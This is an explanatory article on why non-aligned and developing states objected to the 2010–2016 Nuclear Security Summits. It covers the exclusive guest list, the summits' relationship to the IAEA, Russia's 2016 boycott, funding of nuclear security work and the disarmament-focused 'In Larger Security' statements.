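# Non-aligned objections to the Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

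## What were the Nuclear Security Summits?

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, held between 2010 and 2016, about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. US President Barack Obama started them. The United States hosted the first and last in Washington, and South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the two in between. Only invited states could attend, and the invitations went to about fifty, leaving out roughly three-quarters of the world's governments. The leaders issued agreed statements and made many voluntary promises, but they wrote no treaty and founded no organisation. Some developing states, including a few that attended, distrusted the whole arrangement.

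### What "nuclear security" means

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material, or the facilities that hold it. This is a slightly shortened version of the definition used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear matters. Findlay (2014) writes in *Nuclear Security Diplomacy Beyond Summitry* that even supposed experts confuse nuclear security with nuclear safety or non-proliferation, and that some take it to mean the security that states believe they gain from owning nuclear weapons.

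At a research reactor, nuclear security measures such as fences, guards and staff background checks protect against theft and sabotage. Nuclear safety measures, such as cooling systems and emergency drills, address the risk of accidents like the one at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. IAEA inspectors apply safeguards when they count the fuel to check that the government has not diverted it to a weapons programme. Safeguards serve non-proliferation, the aim that no more states acquire nuclear weapons. Disarmament means reducing and eventually eliminating the arsenals of states that already have nuclear weapons.

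### Why terrorists would want uranium or plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, to 5% or less in most power-station fuel. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons generally need around 90%, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Commonly Used Terms*, a glossary for reporters. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. While plutonium remains in spent fuel, intense radiation makes it very hard to handle. Reprocessing separates it from the rest of the fuel and mostly removes that protection, and nearly any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon.

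Producing either material takes expensive facilities and equipment that are hard to obtain. Nikitin (2016) wrote in *The March 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*, a briefing for the US Congress, that many therefore believe a terrorist group could not make its own and would have to steal or buy it from a state's stocks. If that is right, guarding or eliminating those stocks would remove most of the danger. Much of the summits' practical work followed from this reasoning: converting research reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel, shipping HEU back to the United States or Russia, and diluting it until it is useless for a bomb. The summits also addressed the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and is a lesser threat but an easier one to carry out. Not every government thought nuclear terrorism was realistic or urgent, which Nikitin gives as one reason the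 Obama administration wanted a summit.

The programme dealt with civilian material. Findlay estimated that military stocks held about 98% of the world's highly enriched uranium and about half of its plutonium. The leaders affirmed that states must also secure the material in their weapons, but set out no plan for doing so.

### The treaty bargain

Most of the arguments about the summits go back to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. The treaty sorts its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members count as non-nuclear-weapon states. The bargain between them has three parts, which can be read in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN disarmament office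 publishes:

- **Non-proliferation.** Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others to make them (Article I). The rest promise not to acquire them (Article II), and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III).
- **Disarmament.** Every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament (Article VI). There is no deadline.
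- **Peaceful use.** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in line with Articles I and II (Article IV). Those in a position to help others should do so, with regard to the needs of developing areas.

Non-nuclear-weapon states carry out their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every year, subject to inspection. The disarmament commitment they received in return is a promise to negotiate, and many of them think the nuclear powers have been slow to honour it. Members review the treaty roughly every five years. The 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each also ended in deadlock over a single regional issue.

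None of the eleven articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) deals with theft by terrorists. Newer or narrower instruments cover that. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) requires states to protect material in international transit and make its theft a crime. A 2005 Amendment extends the duty of protection to material used, stored or moved within a country, but it needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's parties, which it did not get until 2016. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004, obliges every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. When the summits began, the law on nuclear security was therefore spread across several instruments, and the 2005 Amendment, its most important improvement, still lacked the ratifications it needed.

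### The agency and the two groups

The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs safeguards, promotes the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and works on nuclear safety. Security is its newest task. The agency first drew up guidelines on physical protection in the 1970s and greatly expanded its security work after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It writes recommendations and, when a state asks, sends experts to review that state's security arrangements, but it cannot order a government to improve them.

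Two bodies govern the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The General Conference meets once a year and includes all members (159 in early 2014). The Board of Governors has 35 seats and handles most of the agency's business between those meetings. States with advanced nuclear programmes sit on the Board more or less permanently, while others rotate through elected seats. Any member may raise a nuclear security matter in the General Conference, but only governments with a seat on the Board may raise one there.

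Developing countries coordinate their positions in these settings through two groups with overlapping membership. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) began in 1961 among states that did not want to become pawns of Washington or Moscow. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists 121 members. The movement has a rotating chair but no constitution or permanent secretariat. It decides by consensus, which it takes to mean substantial agreement rather than unanimity. Its joint statements regularly address disarmament and the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Group of 77 (G77) is the developing countries' negotiating group on economic matters. At the IAEA, it speaks together with China on programmes and budgets, including how much money goes to security and how much to technical help.

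Nineteen of the 53 countries invited to the Seoul summit, including Egypt, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, are on NTI's list of Non-Aligned Movement members. About a hundred other members were not invited. Brazil, which later led the summit participants who pressed for disarmament, is not a member.

### Four summits

Obama announced the project in Prague on 5 April 2009, in a speech best known for its commitment to a world without nuclear weapons. In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, Obama (2009) began with American steps towards disarmament, then turned to strengthening the NPT, whose "basic bargain" he called sound, and came last to terrorism, "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security." To counter this threat, he set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years and called for a global summit within one. The summits took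 up this third part of the speech, while disarmament and the NPT continued to be handled elsewhere.

| Summit | Dates | States taking part | Joint pledges by groups of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | none |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | 21 |

The figures come from *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The heads of the UN, the European Union and the IAEA attended in 2010, and Interpol also took part from 2012.

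The 2010 Washington summit was the largest gathering of leaders hosted by an American president since the San Francisco conference that founded the UN in 1945. The White House chose the guests, and 38 of the 47 delegations included a head of state or government. The participants adopted two voluntary documents. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), they adopted Obama's four-year goal, and a Work Plan listed steps such as ratifying the CPPNM Amendment and converting reactors.

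For Seoul, the organisers added Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania. They also widened the agenda to include radioactive sources that could be used in dirty bombs and, a year after Fukushima, the overlap between nuclear safety and security. The same 53 states returned for The Hague, where leaders worked through a scenario involving a radioactive device and discussed whether the summits should continue. Findlay reported that Dutch officials preparing the meeting were encountering "summit fatigue".

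Russia stayed away from the last summit. Its absence was a loss because it holds the world's largest stockpile of nuclear material and had taken back a good deal of highly enriched uranium from former Soviet and Warsaw Pact countries. The boycott began with the preparatory meetings, as relations with the United States worsened, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*. The remaining leaders declared the process over "in this format", according to the Obama administration's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016). They attached action plans for five bodies to continue the work: the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships against the spread of dangerous weapons and materials. Forty states also agreed to set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of officials. Gill (2020), in *Coming Full Circle*, a chapter in a history of the summits,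 considers the group the most noteworthy follow-up because it preserved the core of the preparatory network.

### How a summit worked

Officials did most of the work before the leaders met. Each invited government named a senior official as its "sherpa", supported by "sous-sherpas" who settled the details. The sherpas met three times before the first summit. Later rounds took longer. Preparations for The Hague began in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months ahead, and the sherpas for the 2016 summit met in Washington, Thailand, Lithuania and Kazakhstan before the end of 2015. In many countries, agencies that shared responsibility for nuclear security also had to agree on a policy that their leader could announce, and in some cases this was the first time they had worked closely together.

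The sherpas' main product was the communiqué, a public statement that all the participants accepted. They negotiated it line by line before the leaders approved it. The text needed consensus, so any government could hold out against a sentence it disliked, which made the language soft. The analyst Sharon Squassoni counted the word "encourage" 28 times in the six-page Seoul communiqué.

Leaders made firmer promises on behalf of their own countries, in national pledges called "house gifts" that they brought to the summit, for example to give up a stock of HEU or ratify a treaty. The Arms Control Association counts 67 such pledges by 30 countries in 2010, while the Nuclear Security Summit website lists more than 70 by 32. Governments reported at the next summit on what they had done. No outside body checked these reports, and the pressure to deliver came from the hosts, other participants and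 publicity.

The "gift basket", introduced at the Seoul summit, was a joint pledge that any participant could sign and none could block. Some were small, such as the one among Canada, Mexico and the United States to convert Mexico's research reactor. Others aimed to change general practice. In 2014 the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands led 32 other states in promising to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are otherwise optional. The IAEA published that pledge as INFCIRC/869, an information circular, which is an agency document that can carry a group's statement to all member states and let others sign up to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* praised this "opt-in" method as a promising alternative to standing institutions that seek consensus.

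At the summit, leaders gave national statements and held discussions. In 2010, Obama chaired and asked the other leaders to talk rather than read out speeches. According to Findlay, this only partly worked because few of them shared Obama's interest in the details.

### The objections

Critics among the non-aligned and other developing states raised four objections. They held that a group of invited governments was taking over work that belonged in the IAEA, where every member has a voice. They complained that the summits focused on what terrorists might do with nuclear material and left aside the nuclear powers' own weapons. Some feared that measures against HEU and plutonium, presented as security, would eventually restrict the peaceful programmes that Article IV of the NPT protects. They also suspected that voluntary pledges would become obligations for states that had no part in drafting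 them. A week before the first summit opened, Iranian officials announced that countries not invited would not be bound by its outcome, according to Diehl and Humphrey's *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit*.

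## Did the summits bypass the IAEA?

Only invited governments could speak at a summit, whereas every IAEA member can speak on the yearly resolution that guides the agency's nuclear security work. By 2016 the agency had 168 members and the summits 53 participants, so more than two-thirds of the membership had no part in drafting the communiqués, the Work Plan or the joint pledges. Critics objected that the participants still expected everyone else to adopt the results.

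The summits had no legal power over the agency, but the objection does not depend on their having any. Most participants sat on the agency's Board of Governors permanently or often. Once fifty such governments had agreed on a position among themselves, the other members could accept it or dispute it in Vienna, but they had taken no part in negotiating it. Rauf's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, a section of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, summarises Russia's version of the complaint, which was that the states at the summits could "arbitrarily" develop guidelines and then expect organisations with much broader memberships to follow them.

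### The guest list

American officials first had about 25 states in mind, around half the number they eventually invited. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett 2018) draws on interviews with two of the officials involved. Gary Samore, the American sherpa for the first two summits, said the aim was to focus "on the countries that really count", since only a few states would be relevant to nuclear security. He called large multilateral meetings "a less efficient way to do business". American policymakers worried that a bigger meeting would attract governments intent on obstruction, get sidetracked or produce nothing of substance.

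This argument had considerable merit. The participants estimated that they controlled almost 98% of the world's nuclear material, and a government that has none can't do much to secure it. But the argument became weaker in 2012, when the organisers put radioactive sources on the agenda, because nearly every country has a hospital that uses them. *The IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Since 2016* (Findlay 2019) points out that these sources are the main nuclear security problem for most states.

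Laura Holgate, who handled nuclear security at the White House, gave a different account of the invitation list. She said in 2010 that the United States couldn't invite every country with "any nuclear connectivity", so it had looked for a range of regions, states with and without weapons, and large and small nuclear programmes. Years later she told Matchett that the list had an "intentional diversity", including "ideological diversity", and that the organisers thought this "would be a better way to explain the non-universality". They therefore foresaw the legitimacy problem and hoped a varied list would make a closed meeting easier to defend.

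Findlay adds that officials were reluctant to include Iran, North Korea or Syria, though they did not say so in 2010. The administration also wanted to avoid the quarrels that hold up the NPT review conferences and the UN's disarmament bodies. South Korea did invite North Korea to the 2012 summit, but half-heartedly and on strict conditions. North Korea declined and called the meeting a "childish farce".

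None of these criteria fully explains who was invited. Hungary and Romania, which run nuclear power stations, were not invited until 2012, and Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia, which also run them, were never invited. Gabon was, and Findlay saw no special relevance to nuclear security in some of the six states added in 2012. The hosts never invited Iran, an NPT member with a large nuclear programme, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which have stayed outside the treaty, attended regularly. The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Security Summit Alone Won’t Stop Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) found the selection hard to explain and described an invitation as a badge of political legitimacy. Local media in Azerbaijan celebrated the country's invitation, and one outlet quoted an American academic who took it as proof that Azerbaijan was no longer just "a former republic of the Soviet Union". Iran's exclusion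 in 2016 was reportedly a response to its ballistic missile tests, which have little to do with securing nuclear material.

Matchett accepts that there were practical reasons to leave out Iran and Cuba, whose aims were so far from Washington's, but finds it much harder to justify leaving out Portugal, Belarus and Bulgaria. Holgate estimated that only about ten more states would have come if the invitations had been open to all. If she was right, size alone was a poor reason for a closed list, since ten more delegations would hardly have made a meeting of 53 unmanageable. Her estimate also implies that most of the hundred-odd absent governments did not much want to attend, which weakens the objection to their exclusion.

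The fear of spoilers is harder to judge. When the IAEA held a ministerial conference on nuclear security in 2013, open to all its members, Iran's delegation caused no trouble. The most difficult delegation came from Russia, a summit participant. But in 2015 the agency's members failed to reach consensus on their nuclear security resolution, after the kind of argument about disarmament that Washington had hoped to avoid.

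### Resentment in Vienna

The Washington summit's guest list drew objections at the IAEA within six months. In September 2010, Germany introduced a draft resolution on nuclear security at the General Conference, and one paragraph of its preamble noted that the summit had taken place. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2010), Cuba's delegate replied that nuclear security concerned all members, and that he could not accept a reference to a meeting to which some of them had not been invited. The delegates of Venezuela and Iran agreed with him.

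The argument continued the next day, when Nicaragua's and Venezuela's delegates denied that the summit had been truly international (IAEA, *Record of the Fifth Meeting*, 2010). Libya's delegate said that his country had not attended and was "in no way bound by the work plan". Iran's delegate objected only to the selective way the summit had been put together, and did not dispute its relevance to the agency's work.

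The American delegate answered that the plan would complement the agency's own programme and that uninvited states were welcome to help carry it out. Germany's delegate pointed out that the draft only "noted" the summit, without welcoming it, and that the 2010 NPT review conference had noted it in almost the same words. The comparison was telling because Cuba and Iran are both parties to the NPT. The committee left the text to informal consultations.

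The five states that asked to delete the paragraph had not attended the Washington summit, while the eight that argued for keeping it, including Nigeria and Kazakhstan, had. Egypt, Brazil and Indonesia had also attended. Their delegates spoke on other parts of the draft, often siding with Cuba, but not on this paragraph. Being invited seems to have influenced states' positions more than general sympathy with the critics did.

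For Iran and Cuba, though, the summit was part of a wider grievance about selective bodies. In the same debate, Iran's delegate wanted to delete a reference to UN Security Council resolutions, arguing that the Council was also highly selective. He and his Cuban colleague pointed out that neither country had taken part in adopting the most recent resolution. France's delegate replied that the Council acts for all UN members. Anyone who rejects that answer is unlikely to accept guidance from an informal meeting with no charter. Still, Iran apparently wanted to attend the summits, since its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained at the 2013 conference that it had not been invited.

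The resentment was still evident in 2016, when Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former senior IAEA official who became the agency's Director General in 2019, spoke at a meeting of non-governmental organisations beside that year's summit. The Diplomat quotes him as finding it curious that in Vienna "we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit". If anyone did, he said, a delegation from outside "the club" would object. He understood the objection, asking "why are they going to receive instructions from a club of 53 nations", though Argentina was one of the 53. Matchett confirms that several states kept the summits out of IAEA statements, even where other governments agreed with the substance. Holgate, by then ambassador in Vienna, and two diplomats from other countries said that the backlash had made their work harder. The backlash also made some outsiders wary of joining the summits'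 pledges later.

The objectors were only partly responsible for the IAEA's silence about the summits. Findlay noticed that neither the ministers' declaration at the 2013 conference nor the opening speech by Yukiya Amano, then Director General, mentioned them. But both also left out the UN's Resolution 1540 and every other scheme that the agency did not run, and nobody could have stopped Amano from mentioning the summits in his own speech. Findlay blames the agency's "myopia" about others' work at least as much as its members' sensitivities.

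### Russia walks out

In 2014 Russia took up the objection, though it is not a non-aligned state. It is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and could make itself heard at the IAEA without help. In the 2010 debate its delegate had defended the paragraph about the summit, arguing that the meeting had a direct bearing on the agency's work.

In mid-October 2014 Russia told the United States that it would not take part in preparing the fourth summit, and its officials missed a planning session in Washington later that month. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave its reasons on 5 November in a statement reported by TASS, the Russian state news agency. It objected that the American plan gave special rights to the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands as previous hosts, while most other participants would have no part in drafting the final documents.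 Working groups "of limited composition" would write plans for the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships. The ministry called this "external interference" in organisations that it said had more expertise and democratic procedures. It also argued that participants had already kept most of their promises, leaving presidents and prime ministers little to discuss.

The ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, put the case more sharply in January 2016. According to TASS's *Moscow slams organizers of fourth Nuclear Security Summit*, she described the plans as "instructions" by which a limited group of countries would impose its opinion on these bodies and bypass their own decision-making. She added that this was true "whatever formal status they may have", anticipating the reply that nothing agreed at a summit was binding.

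There are reasons to doubt Moscow's motives. A diplomat familiar with its position spoke of a "changed political atmosphere", which The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* explained as a reference to tensions with the United States over Ukraine. Samore said that nuclear security had become "a victim of geopolitics". Russia had also not reliably supported the IAEA's security work. At the 2013 conference, its ambassador let the ministers' declaration pass by consensus, then took the floor to criticise it, saying among other things that material for military purposes lay outside the agency's mandate.

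The complaint still deserves an answer, because the fourth summit differed from the earlier ones. Participants had previously made general appeals in support of the agency, but this time they intended to issue plans addressed to five named organisations. If the ministry described the arrangements correctly, most of the states excluded from drafting those plans were invited to the summit. Whether the plans amounted to instructions depends on what was in them.

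### What the participants promised the agency

On paper, the summits did not set up a rival to the IAEA, and their defenders could point first to the communiqués. In 2010 the leaders affirmed the agency's "essential role", and in 2012 they strengthened this to an "essential responsibility and central role". In 2014 they named the agency's published guidance as the basis for domestic security measures, and in 2016 they added that it should lead in coordinating the work of other international bodies.

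Amano also attended in person. The American delegate in Vienna described him as an observer at the first summit, though Findlay reports that he could participate fully in all of them. He was also at the last one, as he mentioned to nuclear companies in *IAEA Director General's Statement at Nuclear Industry Summit* (Amano, 2016). His presence is only limited evidence that the summits did not bypass the agency. States tend to push international organisations to the margins of such meetings, and in 2010 the leaders discussed the agency's role over lunch rather than in a formal session. Neither of the first two summits gave the IAEA any new task or collective funding, although several participants made their own donations or agreed to host its expert reviews.

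The Nuclear Security Summit's *Action Plan in Support of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), to which Russia had objected in advance, is cautious, though it ought to be the best evidence that the summits did not bypass the agency. Participants undertook to carry it out "consistent with national laws, policies, procedures, capacities, and available resources", and in the communiqué, as published by the Obama administration, they repeated that they would do so voluntarily. Of the plan's forty numbered actions, 25 begin with the words "Advocate for the IAEA to". These 25 include developing guidance on cyber attacks, holding regular information exchanges and helping states to keep stocks of separated plutonium low, much of which the agency was already doing.

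The promises about the participants' own conduct are somewhat firmer. Governments said they would attend the agency's ministerial meetings at a high level, meet the intent of its main security recommendations, invite its reviewers "periodically" and share more of what the reviewers found. They used the words "commit to" only once, when those that had ratified the 2005 Amendment to the physical protection convention promised to urge the rest to ratify it. They also promised "reliable and sufficient resources" for the agency's security programme, without naming a sum, and said they would keep contributing to its security fund "on a voluntary basis".

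Findlay reviewed the plan a week later in *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA*, a blog post for Harvard's Belfer Center. He called it "more wish list than action plan". The participants could offer the agency "serving suggestions" but not orders. They gave it no new powers and pledged no specific new funds, and the plan's wording was too vague to hold governments even to their political promises. He did find some value in the plan, since there had been strong opposition to any IAEA role in nuclear security in the early 2000s and now some fifty leaders were endorsing one in detail.

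Zakharova's word "instructions" was wrong, because no state outside the summits had to do anything and the IAEA's Board could have ignored the action plan. The participants wrote that they would pursue its goals "in our roles as Member States" and through the agency's "decision-making bodies", so they intended to work within the agency. The weaker objection about sequence is still reasonable, because a large and influential part of the membership agreed on a lobbying programme in private before taking it to the agency. A follow-up group of officials was to carry on the work. Under the joint statement in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), it meets every year on the margins of the General Conference.

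However, groups of states in Vienna routinely agree their positions in private, including the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement. A developing country can join those groups, but an uninvited state could not join a summit. The summit participants also had far more money and more influence over the Board. The complaint is therefore more about unequal power than about agreeing positions in private.

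A small group of states also led the drafting at the IAEA, even though all members could take part in its General Conference. In September 2016 France presented the nuclear security resolution to the conference on behalf of 34 sponsors. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Meeting* (2016), Brazil's delegate complained that the drafters had not properly discussed or reflected some of the proposals made to them, and asked for a full list of amendments. Twelve other delegations backed his request. Singapore's said that the procedure should have been more inclusive and transparent. France's delegate, who had said when introducing the draft that consultations with all members began in early July, answered that a complete list would be difficult to compile. Nine of the thirteen complaining states, including Brazil, Singapore, South Africa and China, had taken part in the summits, so the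 dispute was not between summit participants and excluded states. The drafters did agree to circulate a list of the amendments proposed in the committee and to mark which wording they had kept from the year before, whereas states excluded from a summit had nobody there to ask for such changes.

### Who wanted the agency to do this work?

Some of the objectors had not always wanted nuclear security to belong to the IAEA, which weakens their case. The agency's Statute, in force since 1957, never mentions the subject, and some governments long argued that the agency had no mandate for it. According to Findlay, only a few years before 2013 it would have been impossible to get ministers to acknowledge a major role for the agency. In early 2014 he still counted Russia and some of the "radical" members of the Non-Aligned Movement among those contesting it. The Diplomat reports that Grossi, in the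 speech in which he described the taboo on mentioning the summits, named two obstacles to the agency's work: the gap between the 53 summit participants and the agency's 168 members, and the members' own reluctance to let the agency take the lead.

It would be unfair to attribute this to every critic. Findlay names only Russia, and Cuba's delegate began his 2010 objection by declaring support for the IAEA's security activities. By 2016 the African Group, speaking through Tunisia, fully recognised the agency's central role, because no other widely accepted intergovernmental body had a remit covering all nuclear material and facilities.

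Brazil, Iran and India accepted the IAEA as the right forum and wanted a say in the rules, but they also wanted the rules to be loose. In the 2010 debate, Brazil's delegate asked that the draft resolution call on states to "take into account" the agency's security recommendations rather than "apply" them. Iran's delegate wanted the resolution to invite states to "consider becoming party" to an agreement rather than to join it. The American delegate protested that this would water down the resolution's moral force. India's delegate proposed replacing "to take measures" with "to consider taking measures". Brazil and India had both been at the summit.

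### Who pays for it

The objectors' position is hardest to defend on funding. All IAEA members must contribute to the agency's regular budget, and it also accepts voluntary donations. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the Board approved the agency's first comprehensive plan against nuclear terrorism and created the Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it from donations. Findlay estimated in 2019 that the Fund still paid for around 80% of the agency's substantive security work, while the regular budget mostly covered the cost of running the responsible division. He traces this to the old disagreement about whether nuclear security was a core function of the agency.

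In 2017 the Fund received pledges of €44.1 million from 16 member states and the European Commission. The agency spent only about €26.5 million from voluntary sources on security that year, so the immediate problem was the terms of the funding rather than the amount. Donors often tie their money to particular projects, countries or regions. Staff paid from the Fund get contracts of no more than two years, and their knowledge is lost when they leave. If a few large donors lose interest, the work can suffer at short notice. Findlay's deeper worry is that the system divides members into donors and recipients, and gives the impression that only rich countries care about nuclear security.

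Developing countries have nevertheless defended voluntary funding for years. In April 2025, during consultations on the IAEA's next four-year security plan, the Group of 77 and China accepted the agency's "central role" and insisted that member states must set its priorities (Group of 77, 2025). They also reiterated that nuclear security "should continue to be funded only by extrabudgetary voluntary resources". The word "continue" is a little misleading, since the regular budget already funded a small part of the work, and that contribution had risen by an estimated 6% in 2018.

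Security competes with the IAEA's other work for a limited budget. The agency divides its activities into promotional ones, which help members use nuclear technology, and non-promotional ones, such as inspections, safety and security. Many developing countries belong to the agency largely for the promotional side, above all technical cooperation, which provides them with equipment, training and expert advice. When the regular budget stays flat in real terms, as it has for most of the period, extra money for security has to come from somewhere else. In 2016 Guatemala's delegate warned that a paragraph on allocating funds for security would mean taking them from other programmes. According to the IAEA record of a later session, Egypt's delegate wanted members only to "consider" providing such funds, and opposed another paragraph because it would upset the balance between promotional and other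 work. In its 2025 statement the Group of 77 likewise asked that security not undermine the priorities of technical cooperation.

This order of priorities is sensible for a country with no reactors and too few radiotherapy machines. The demands that all members decide on nuclear security and that those most worried about it pay for it are compatible in principle, but they conflict in practice because donors can attach conditions to their money without having to persuade the General Conference. By keeping nuclear security out of the regular budget, the Group of 77 has protected the programmes its members value, but it has also left much of the choice of what the agency does about security to a small number of mostly wealthy governments.

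## Did putting security first push disarmament aside?

American officials deliberately kept disarmament off the summits' agenda. In Suzuki's interview *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration* (2018), Laura Holgate recalled that they tried to keep the meetings "protected from that disarmament debate", because governments could have it elsewhere, "such as Geneva, New York". The Conference on Disarmament sits in Geneva, and NPT members usually hold their review conferences in New York. One of those conferences was due in May 2010, a month after the first summit. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, American diplomats worked hard to explain how the two meetings differed.

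Egypt had a strong reason to connect nuclear security with disarmament. It wanted a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, an aim directed above all at Israel, which has never confirmed that it has a nuclear arsenal. The disarmament lawyer John Burroughs explained in IPS's *Is the U.S. Going Soft on Israeli, Indian & Pakistani Nukes?* (2010) that NPT members would not have extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 without a resolution on such a zone, which the United States, Britain and Russia were to promote. He expected progress on the zone to decide whether the NPT review conference in May 2010 could agree on anything.

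Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cancelled his trip to the summit a few days before it opened. Egypt Independent reported that Israeli officials had told Israeli media that Egypt and Turkey planned to bring up Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, mentioned the zone in his opening remarks anyway. Obama followed the usual American practice of not commenting on whether Israel had nuclear weapons. Burroughs noted that the zone's importance for the review conference did not come up.

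The administration readily mentioned disarmament when it had progress to report. At a lunch during the summit, Vice-President Joe Biden told the leaders that American and non-aligned goals had "never been closer", Daily Maverick reported. He cited the arms-reduction treaty that the United States and Russia had signed the week before.

Disarmament came up again when officials drafted the later communiqués. Before the Seoul summit, several governments pressed for stronger wording on it, which CSIS reports held up agreement until the final days. The communiqué mentioned disarmament only as one of the participants' "shared goals", alongside non-proliferation and peaceful use. Before the 2014 summit, the Netherlands, as host, and several other countries wanted more attention to military nuclear material. The Arms Control Association (2015), in a progress report on the joint pledges, found no specific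 language about such material in that summit's communiqué.

Washington was partly responsible for this. CSIS points out that when nuclear security was a low-level technical matter, the dispute over stalled disarmament largely didn't affect it. Washington made the subject important enough to argue over by raising it to the level of presidents.

### The "In Larger Security" statements

Governments that could not get disarmament into the communiqué could still raise it in a "gift basket", a joint statement by a group of participants. At The Hague in 2014, fifteen participants led by Brazil issued one called "In Larger Security". They were Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, Ukraine and Vietnam. Sixteen signed the 2016 statement, as Nigeria and Thailand joined and Ukraine dropped out. No nuclear-armed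 state or NATO member signed either statement.

Holgate described the gift basket as a "cri de coeur", more a declaration than a plan of work. That is fair to the second statement but not to the first, which made practical requests. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the 2014 signatories wanted protection to cover military as well as civilian stockpiles. They asked nuclear-weapon states to report regularly on the security of their arsenals, share information about how they protect the facilities that hold military material, and help set up a mechanism for doing so. A government could have met all of these requests without giving up any warheads. Several signatories repeated them at the IAEA's General Conference that September.

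Two years later, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said that no such mechanism existed, in a summit speech published by his ministry, the Ministério das Relações Exteriores. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), which had sixteen signatories, endorsed the "core message" of 2014 but did not repeat the request for reports. It now demanded steps to "secure, reduce and irreversibly eliminate" the arsenals and the material behind them. It also raised new grievances: the failure of the 2015 NPT review conference, a nuclear test ban treaty still not in force after 20 years, and the nuclear powers' plans to modernise their weapons. Its last sentence left room for new "legally binding instruments" to prohibit nuclear arms.

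Their argument began from a point all the participants had accepted, that a state must secure all its nuclear material, including the material in its weapons. They argued that because civilian programmes hold a "relatively small quantity" of the dangerous material, governments cannot strengthen nuclear security by working on civilian material alone. Vieira told the summit that 83% of the world's weapons-usable material was in military facilities.

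The summits' organisers saw the terrorist threat as a reason to lock up or remove nuclear material, while the sixteen saw it as a reason to disarm sooner, since somebody may steal weapons or material for as long as they exist. The sixteen thought the nuclear powers were moving away from disarmament, and that heavy reliance on nuclear weapons for defence "may well fuel proliferation" and weaken nuclear security everywhere. They concluded that total elimination was the "only absolute guarantee" against the use of nuclear weapons, and that any future work on nuclear security should also deal with the arsenals.

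Brazil said in its *National Statement* (2016) to the Nuclear Security Summit that the danger of a terrorist bomb must not "overshadow" the fact that a nuclear detonation by a state would be just as catastrophic and illegitimate. The sixteen accordingly called the thousands of existing weapons the "greatest and most immediate risk for humanity", much as Obama had described the threat from terrorists in Prague.

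The real disagreement was probably over this ranking of threats. Holgate said that the United States and most northern countries did not agree that states' weapons were the largest nuclear danger, or that disarmament would remove the risk of nuclear terrorism. She also admitted that most countries, including most of those in the room, did not really believe that nuclear terrorism was a serious threat, whatever they signed, and that the organisers had "papered over" this disagreement. In Vienna, she found that opinion split roughly between north and south. New Zealand, Kazakhstan and, in 2014, Ukraine don't fit that pattern very well.

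### How much of the material is military?

Everyone in this dispute agreed that most of the material was military, but their figures look hard to reconcile. Findlay put the military share at about 98% for HEU and about half for plutonium. Martin Malin, in the Belfer Center's *The gift of reminding everyone that disarmament still matters*, put it at nearly 85% of a combined total of about 2,000 tons. Vieira's figure was 83%.

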